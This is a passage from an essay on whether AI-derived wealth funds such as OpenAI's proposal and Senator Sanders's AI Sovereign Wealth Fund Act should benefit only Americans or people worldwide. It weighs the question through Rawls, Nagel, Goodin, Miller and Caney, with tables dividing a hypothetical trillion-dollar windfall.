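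OpenAI left open where the fund would get its money. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, recalls an earlier suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. If the companies issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, it would own half of each company after about 27 years.

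By June, OpenAI and the government were discussing a smaller plan, in which the company would donate shares to the government instead of selling them, though the Free Press Journal reported that they had not agreed on final terms. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, gives industry estimates of 1 to 5 percent for the stake. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a 5 percent stake would have been worth about $125 for each American. A fund that paid out a twentieth of its value each year would have given each of them about $6 a year.

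OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls the fund "national" and says it is for "all citizens". The only explicitly international idea on the list is a network of institutes to share information about AI's risks. Progress.org's summary of *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* reports that the full document concentrates on the United States, but adds that the conversation "must ultimately be global". OpenAI wants "people everywhere" to be able to use AI, but its proposals offer ownership only to citizens. Someone who defends limiting the fund to citizens might draw the line in roughly the same place.

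Some of OpenAI's later spending is more international. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company announced 14 grants worth $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for its models. One grant pays the Windfall Trust to run working groups on economic policy, including one on international coordination. The OpenAI Foundation also plans to fund the use of AI in public services around the world. These projects may help people abroad but don't give them a stake in the company.

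### A transfer of half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger scheme, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. Each large AI company would issue enough new shares for a public fund to own half of it. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so an investor with 10 of the original shares would see her stake fall from 10 percent to 5. The bill covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business within 90 days.

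The fund could spend 5 percent of its market value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that this would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America, or about $350 billion a year in total. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares. Without sales, most of the money would have to come from dividends, and because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. That looks optimistic for this industry. Zuckerman (2026) observes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to make a profit.

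In late August the bill was still a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. In *An End to AI Competition?*, the American Action Forum objects that a government seat in the boardroom would create perverse incentives, and that the threshold would probably cover many companies besides the industry's leaders. Other critics told The Center Square that companies would move abroad. Sanders anticipated this, and under the bill a company that merged with a foreign one but kept its management and a quarter of its staff in the United States would generally still count as American, unless it also did substantial business in its new home country.

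*AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports a poll of 1,690 American adults in which 69 percent supported the transfer. Support fell only to 64 percent when the question mentioned Sanders.

Sanders justified the bill to the Senate by arguing that because AI draws on what people everywhere have learned, its wealth "must benefit humanity", as Thomson Reuters reported. But the bill provides for payments to "the American people" and a decent standard of living for everyone in the United States, which leaves out the roughly 96 percent of humanity that lives elsewhere. If shared knowledge gives people a claim to the money, people in other countries have a claim too. The $350 billion, divided equally among everyone alive, would come to about $42 each. Sanders could reply that humanity also benefits if the American public can slow down a dangerous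 technology, but that benefit is not a share of the wealth.

Some foreigners would lose money. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund built from oil revenue, holds shares in thousands of companies worldwide. Its stake in any company the bill covered would fall by half, and Norwegians would receive none of the payments. American shareholders would lose as much per share, but they would get the $1,000.

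The choice between citizens and residents also matters. Blake thinks a state owes equal shares to everyone it coerces through its laws, including a Mexican nurse who lives and pays taxes in Texas. OpenAI's fund for citizens would leave her out, but Sanders's promise of a decent standard of living covers everyone in the country.

### The debate over a federal fund

In 2025, before either proposal, President Trump ordered officials to plan a federal wealth fund. In June 2026 he said that AI companies might give shares to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that the government would probably need authorization from Congress to hold the shares.

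Economists from both left and right object that the United States has no surplus to invest. Norway saves its oil revenue, while the American government would have to borrow. If it borrowed $100 billion to buy AI shares and their price then halved, taxpayers would still owe the full $100 billion. The objection is much weaker against donated shares, which cost the government nothing.

Zuckerman suspects that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition, since the government would profit from their success. Such a fund could also hurt people abroad. If every American received a dividend from AI profits, voters would have a reason to oppose cheaper access for poor countries or compulsory licences for products developed with AI.

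Other governments are thinking about their own publics. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in British AI companies and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said after a labour dispute at Samsung that the benefits of AI "must also go to the public".

### What firms and states each owe

Whether defenders of the domestic limit must support national funds over global ones depends on whose money it is. Rawls's principles govern a society's basic structure, and he warned in *A Theory of Justice* that they might not suit private associations. For example, a church does not have to spend its collection on the worst-off people in the country, and a university does not have to admit students according to the difference principle.

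A company that gives away its own money is in a similar position. It does not make laws in anyone's name or force people to obey them, so Nagel's and Blake's reasons for equality among citizens don't apply to it. If OpenAI gave 5 percent of its shares to the world's poorest billion people, poor Americans could not complain of being denied an egalitarian share, because OpenAI never owed them one. It would owe them what it owes people elsewhere, such as honesty and compensation for any harm it did.

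However, the state decides how much money the company has available to give away. Tax, patent and company law belong to the basic structure, so poorer citizens can ask whether those laws let the company keep too much. If a fair tax would take $30 billion of its $100 billion profit, the company can't avoid the tax by sending that $30 billion to Malawi. The claim to a fair tax doesn't settle what the company should do with the remaining $70 billion.

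The comparison with a church is weaker for a company that supplies the software for a country's hospitals, courts and tax office, since people can leave a church far more easily than they can avoid such a company. But this doesn't give the company's home country priority, because people in Kenya who depended on the software could also demand fair treatment.

Public ownership brings the state's duties into a company's decisions. A government with a small stake and no votes controls only its own dividends, but under Sanders's bill, a seven-person commission would control half the votes, enough to block a large gift abroad if the gift needed majority shareholder approval. The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, some of which would help foreigners, though none refers to them specifically.

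The bill would also let the commission's representatives on company boards pursue those goals at public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its stated purpose refers to the long-term benefit of humanity. If that purpose conflicted with the commission's goals, the representatives could put the goals first without fear of a lawsuit.

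### Why a government might put citizens first

One argument for national funds is that a government acts as its people's agent. A lawyer can work for her client without thinking that he matters more than anyone else, and a government can do the same for its citizens. So putting citizens first is compatible with equal moral consideration.

But an agent can't release people from their own obligations. A lawyer who manages a client's estate must pay its debts, even if the client's children want the money. If Americans have a duty to help people in desperate need, as both Singer and Nagel think they do, their government can't cancel it by acting on their behalf. The argument supports putting citizens first with whatever is left after the government has met such duties.

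Supporters can also argue that citizens should come first because they bear the losses. Workers may lose their jobs, and the Congressional Research Service notes that society as a whole could bear some of the damage if the investment boom collapsed. This is a good reason to compensate people who lose out, but many of them live abroad. A freelance translator in Kenya who has lost her clients to AI has a better claim to compensation than an American whose shares have doubled.

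Public investment gives citizens a stronger claim. If British taxpayers spend £10 million on a tenth of a start-up that later becomes worth £1 billion, they have a good claim to their £100 million stake, since they also risked losing the £10 million. Citizens take no such risk when their government receives shares as a gift or a tax. Sanders's office stresses that the companies, not the government, will bear the losses if the shares fall in value. That makes the plan attractive to voters, but it also means citizens can't justify keeping the proceeds as a reward for risk. They could point instead to their spending on universities and research, though taxpayers in other countries have also paid for research that AI companies use.

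### Goodin on assigned responsibility

The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a different account of why states look after their own citizens. In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), he begins by observing that states often treat their citizens worse than foreigners. A government may conscript its own people or take their land to build a road, but it may not do either to people across the border. So special duties to citizens can't simply mean that their interests count for more.

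Goodin also rejects the idea that a country is a club whose members owe each other a return for their contributions. Such a club would have little reason to support severely disabled citizens who contribute less than they need, and it would owe a lot to foreign residents who contribute a great deal.

Goodin proposes instead that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that people carry them out better by dividing them up. If a hundred people swim out to save one drowning man, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. She has a special responsibility for the swimmers on her beach, but not because they matter more than swimmers elsewhere. In his view, states are assigned the care of their own citizens for much the same reason.

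It follows that anyone whose assigned protector can't protect them remains everyone's responsibility. States also need the means to do the work assigned to them. If our lifeguard has three boats and the lifeguard on the next beach has none, it would be absurd to keep all three on the grounds that our swimmers come first.

National funds would be a reasonable division of labour if every country could tax the AI companies whose products it used or whose effects it had to deal with. But the United States can demand shares from the leading American companies, and Malawi cannot. If AI also reduced demand for Malawian workers, Malawi's government would have greater needs and less to tax. On Goodin's view, Americans could still have a national fund, but they would owe part of the money to people whose own governments couldn't meet their needs.

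How much Americans would owe depends on the general duties that states divide among themselves. If these duties only require that everyone has enough, the American contribution could end once other governments could ensure this themselves. If they include Caney's duty of equal opportunity, the contribution would be much larger and might never end. Goodin's account covers how general duties are assigned but not which ones exist, so Rawls or Miller could accept much of it and still hold that duties of equality apply only among fellow citizens.

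Miller raised a more basic objection in *On Nationality* (1995). If the aim is to protect everyone as well as possible, it seems strange to make Swedes responsible for Swedes and Somalis responsible for Somalis, because the richest people then look after those who need the least help. He concluded that duties to compatriots must have some other source, such as the ties between members of a nation.

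Goodin can answer that governments know their own citizens' needs and already have the schools, courts and tax offices to meet them, so it makes sense for Somalia to run Somali schools even if Sweden helps to pay for them. This is a good defence of local administration but a weaker account of loyalty, because most people who feel they owe something to their country don't think of it as an administrative convenience. But Miller also believes in a global minimum, so even if he is right about loyalty, he can't defend a national fund that ignores people below that minimum.

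### When a state wants what a firm has promised abroad

Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 billion, pays $25 billion in tax and has promised $10 billion to people abroad. The government then wants another $10 billion for its poorer citizens. It can get the money in two ways, shown here in billions of dollars:

| | Government | People abroad | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tax | 25 | 10 | 65 |
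| The tax takes the pledge | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| The tax falls on shareholders | 35 | 10 | 55 |

The poorer citizens receive the same amount either way. Even if they have a stronger claim than people abroad, that claim doesn't justify taking the pledge while the shareholders keep $65 billion. The government would have to show that shareholders already pay as much as they can without discouraging the investment that produces the profits.

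If it can show this, the two claims do conflict. Promising money to someone does not usually exempt it from tax. Someone who promises her salary to a friend still owes income tax on it. Otherwise, a company could avoid tax by pledging money to a foundation it controls. So a government does not wrong foreigners merely by taxing the company before it pays them. But if the $10 billion would have paid for clinics that the government had a duty to help provide, the government still has that duty after taking the money, and would have to help replace what it took.

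Citizens may also be paying for part of the pledge. If the company can deduct the $10 billion from its taxable profits and the tax rate is 21 percent, the government gives up $2.1 billion in revenue. Voters can reasonably want a say over that $2.1 billion, which is a weaker claim than a right to the whole $10 billion.

Sanders's bill would create a conflict of this kind over shares. If an AI company had 100 shares and had set aside 5 of them in a fund for people abroad, issuing 100 new shares to the American fund would cut the foreign fund's stake from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and the American fund would gain the difference. Congress could let the foreign fund keep 5 percent, which would leave the other private shareholders with 45 percent of the company instead of 47.5 percent. The bill contains no such exemption.

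## How one windfall would be divided under each view

This example compares how much each theory would have a country give up when a national fund and a foreign one compete for the same money. Suppose the US government receives an extra $1 trillion a year from AI companies, nearly three times what Senator Sanders's fund would pay out. Suppose also that the government has already compensated anyone the companies harmed, and that the sum doesn't depend on how the government uses it.

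The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion and the U.S. population at about 342.6 million. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people in extreme poverty, defined as living on less than $3.00 a day.

| Who receives the $1 trillion | Number of people | Payment per person each year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on earth | 8.2 billion | $122 |
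| People in extreme poverty | 811 million | $1,233 |
| US residents | 342.6 million | $2,919 |

A payment of $1,233 a year is $3.38 a day, so it would more than double the income of anyone now below the $3.00 line. The gain would be even larger in practice, because the line is measured at American prices and a dollar usually buys more in a poor country. Dividing the trillion equally among everyone would give each person 33 cents a day, and only about $99 billion would reach people in extreme poverty. These figures are approximate, and the United Nations' *No poverty* (2026) counts 826 million extremely poor people, which would lower their payment to $1,211.

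People who think the whole sum should stay in the United States can still disagree about how to divide it. An equal split would give each resident $2,919. The domestic difference principle favours the worst-off group, and if the money went only to the poorest tenth of residents, they would get about $29,000 each. Poorer Americans therefore have a lot to lose if foreigners' claims come first.

### The price of ending extreme poverty

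Some of the views require only that people abroad have enough, so their cost depends on how much money it takes to bring people up to that level. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the cost of doing this with cash payments, using household surveys from 34 countries where 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people live. Governments rarely know how much a household lives on, so the study uses statistical models to set each household's payment based on things officials can check, such as what its house is made of.

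It finds that reducing extreme poverty to 1 percent of the world's population would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28 percent of world output. That estimate uses an older, lower poverty line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices. Moving to the $3.00 line raised the cost by 64 percent in the 34 countries. The same increase worldwide would bring the cost to about $500 billion a year, and some 80 million people would still be extremely poor.

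In the 34 countries, the payments cost four times as much as they would if officials knew exactly how poor each household was. But they still cost far less than a basic income at the $2.15 line for everyone in those countries, which would take about $1.1 trillion a year, more than the entire windfall.

The United States might not have to pay the whole $500 billion, since governments of poor countries could contribute. But few could fund the payments alone. Under the $2.15 line, the payments would cost an average of 16 percent of national income across the 34 countries. The effects of sending so much money from abroad are also uncertain. The inflow could push up exchange rates and hurt exporters, though in one study in rural Kenya, village economies grew by about $2.50 for every dollar they received.

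### What each view asks of the trillion

The amounts in this table are rough, and the 5 percent in the middle-views row is the invented figure from the earlier example.

| View | Who has a claim | How much of the $1 trillion | When the claim ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's duty of assistance | Burdened societies | Whatever they need to build decent institutions, partly in forms other than money | When they can sustain just or decent institutions, even if they are still relatively poor |
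| Miller's global minimum | Each person who lacks what a decent life requires | Enough to fill the gap, probably more than $500 billion | When that person reaches the minimum |
| Nagel's humanitarian duty | People in extreme need | Perhaps $500 billion, if giving it involves no serious sacrifice | When nobody is in extreme need |
| Middle views | People who share rules, trade or public goods | A fair share of what they produce together, such as a share of $50 billion if that is 5 percent, and some say over the rules | When the shared rules or cooperation end |
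| Global difference principle | The worst-off people in the world | Whatever amount helps them most, possibly all of it | At no fixed level, but transfers stop where more would leave the worst-off with less |
| Caney's equality of opportunity | People with worse opportunities than equally able and motivated people elsewhere | Whatever closes the gap, probably all of it | When their opportunities are equal |
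| Shared-knowledge claim | Everyone, or everyone who contributes | A significant benefit, though not necessarily an equal one | At no threshold |

The $500 billion is a poor measure of what Rawls's duty requires, because payments to households don't repair courts or tax offices. Repairing them might cost less than the payments but could take decades.

Miller's minimum could cost much more than $500 billion, because it includes education and health care as well as food. The World Bank reports that 3.7 billion people have less than $8.30 a day to live on, and that a single setback could push most of them back into poverty. The trillion would give each of them $270 a year, or 74 cents a day. Just raising the 811 million poorest from $3.00 to $8.30 a day would take about $1.6 trillion a year in purchasing power, though the cost in actual dollars would be lower. A sufficiency principle with a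 high enough threshold could therefore use up the windfall as completely as an egalitarian one.

The division also depends on whether other rich countries pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw on the idea that everyone with a duty to help should first aim to do their fair share, and may then have to "pick up the slack" if others refuse. Suppose America's fair share of the $500 billion is half. If the other rich countries gave nothing, America would either pay $250 billion and leave many people in need, or pay the full $500 billion. Under Nagel's test, it would have little excuse to stop at $250 billion, because paying the full amount would still leave it $500 billion, or about $1,460 for each US resident.

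On Sangiovanni's view, the sum depends on how much of the windfall comes from public goods that countries sustain together. If that portion is 5 percent and fair shares are equal, each person would get about $6. If open science and common technical standards account for 40 percent, each would get $49. The amount doesn't depend on need, so someone who holds this view must appeal to another duty to explain why a starving person should get more than $49.

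Equality of opportunity would probably cost the most. The Global Justice Project's *The Global Justice Report*, which sets out a plan for worldwide redistribution up to 2100, shows education spending ranging from €210 per person a year in sub-Saharan Africa to €4,140 in North America and Oceania. The report estimates that a fund giving everyone immediate access to schooling and health care at the level of rich countries would need about 40 percent of world output each year, or roughly $48 trillion. The windfall would cover about 2 percent of that. Equal spending would not guarantee equal opportunities, and Caney doesn't commit himself to this plan, but on any similar estimate the windfall would fall far short of the amount needed.

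The amount is least definite for shared knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say it depends on factors such as how badly off people are, what they contributed, how large the benefits are, and whether governments are doing their part. These can conflict, since the people who contributed most are often not the poorest.

### Why the worst-off may prefer unequal shares

If the windfall is a fixed sum, as assumed so far, a global difference principle would direct all of it to the worst-off people, and the accountant in Lisbon would get nothing. The poorest would receive money first, and the next-poorest group would begin to share in it once the two groups were level.

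In practice, the size of the windfall may depend on how much of it companies and investors expect to keep. Suppose the world has 100 people, 80 of whom are poor. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Share that goes to the poor | Total gains | The poor receive | Others keep | Gain for each poor person | Gain for each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 2.5 | 40 |
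| 50% | 700 | 350 | 350 | 4.4 | 17.5 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 | 3 | 3 |

Sharing 80 percent gives each person an equal 3 units. Under a global difference principle, the best share is 50 percent, because each poor person then gets 4.4 units, even though everyone else gets four times as much. The principle also rules out the 20 percent share, which produces the most wealth but leaves the poor with the least.

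The principle would favor an 80 percent share over a 50 percent one if investors would build the same AI systems while keeping only a fifth of the gains. The total would stay at 1,000, and the poor would get 800. Someone who defends a low tax on AI profits by appealing to the world's poor therefore needs evidence that a higher tax would shrink the total enough to leave the poor with less, not just that it would discourage some investment.

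The principle also applies to people's whole position, not just to their share of the windfall. If each poor person started with 1 unit and each other person with 30, equal gains of 3 would leave them with 4 and 33. So the principle does not require dividing a windfall equally, and doing so would not make people equal.

### Agreement while people are still destitute

Under every view in the table, the United States would have to share some of the trillion today if other countries and donors left the poorest people without help. Rawls and Nagel, who reject global equality, still require help for burdened societies or people in extreme need. The middle views are less clear about people who take little part in international cooperation, but Risse counts basic needs among the grounds of justice, and the others are compatible with a separate humanitarian duty.

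The first few hundred billion dollars would go to many of the same people under most of these views. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* compares payments designed to reduce poverty with payments designed to maximise total welfare, assuming that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. With the same budget for each country, the payments aimed at poverty achieve only 1 percent less welfare. A defender of Singer's principle and a defender of a minimum income could therefore run almost the same programme for different reasons. The comparison doesn't test how they would divide money between countries, since it fixes each country's budget in advance.

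Rawls would put more of the money into institutions, and an equal global dividend would send most of it to people who aren't extremely poor. But donors spend so much less than this that these differences have little effect on what they should do next. According to the United Nations, donors' grants for reducing poverty fell to $19.1 billion in 2024, about 4% of the $500 billion.

Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than that figure suggests. In a 2026 survey cited in the same cost study, 73.5 percent of respondents in nine rich countries said they would support giving 0.5 percent of rich countries' output as aid to governments in poor ones. That would roughly cover the $304 billion. But respondents didn't have to choose between that aid and a cheque for themselves, as American voters would if the alternative were $2,919 each.

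### Disagreement once everyone has enough

Now suppose every country has a decent government and everyone has reached Miller's minimum, but average incomes are still ten times as high in the richest countries as in the poorest. The windfall continues at $1 trillion a year.

Rawls, Miller and Nagel would no longer require the United States to send any of the windfall abroad, except to compensate for harm or pay what it owed under fair terms of trade. It could pay every resident the full $2,919. Sangiovanni would still set aside a fair share of whatever countries had produced together. A global difference principle would still require transfers to the worst-off people as long as these improved their position, and Caney would require transfers until equally able and motivated people had equal opportunities.

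This point is harder to identify, because people can be above a poverty line only as long as someone pays them every year. If the payments stopped, they would be poor again and have the same claim as before. The claims under Nagel's and Miller's views therefore end for good only when people can stay above the threshold without further help. That may take a long time. The World Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless growth per person speeds up.

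A government could bring the date forward by saving. If it spent $500 billion of the windfall on payments each year and invested the other $500 billion at 5 percent after inflation, it would have about $10 trillion within 15 years. The returns could then cover the payments indefinitely. Nagel could accept that later windfalls belonged at home. Rawls would probably not be satisfied, because a society that relied on an American fund to feed its people would hardly be managing its own affairs. Giving recipient countries control of the fund would help, but they would still need institutions able to run it.

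The Global Justice Project would instead bring every country's average national income to €5,000 per person a month by 2100. The average now ranges from €290 in sub-Saharan Africa to €4,590 in North America and Oceania. The plan's global fund would pay every country the same amount per head, which would be a far larger share of income in poor countries. Rawls would object that his industrial and leisurely countries would end up equally rich. Caney might object too, since his principle allows incomes to differ when people with equal opportunities make different choices.
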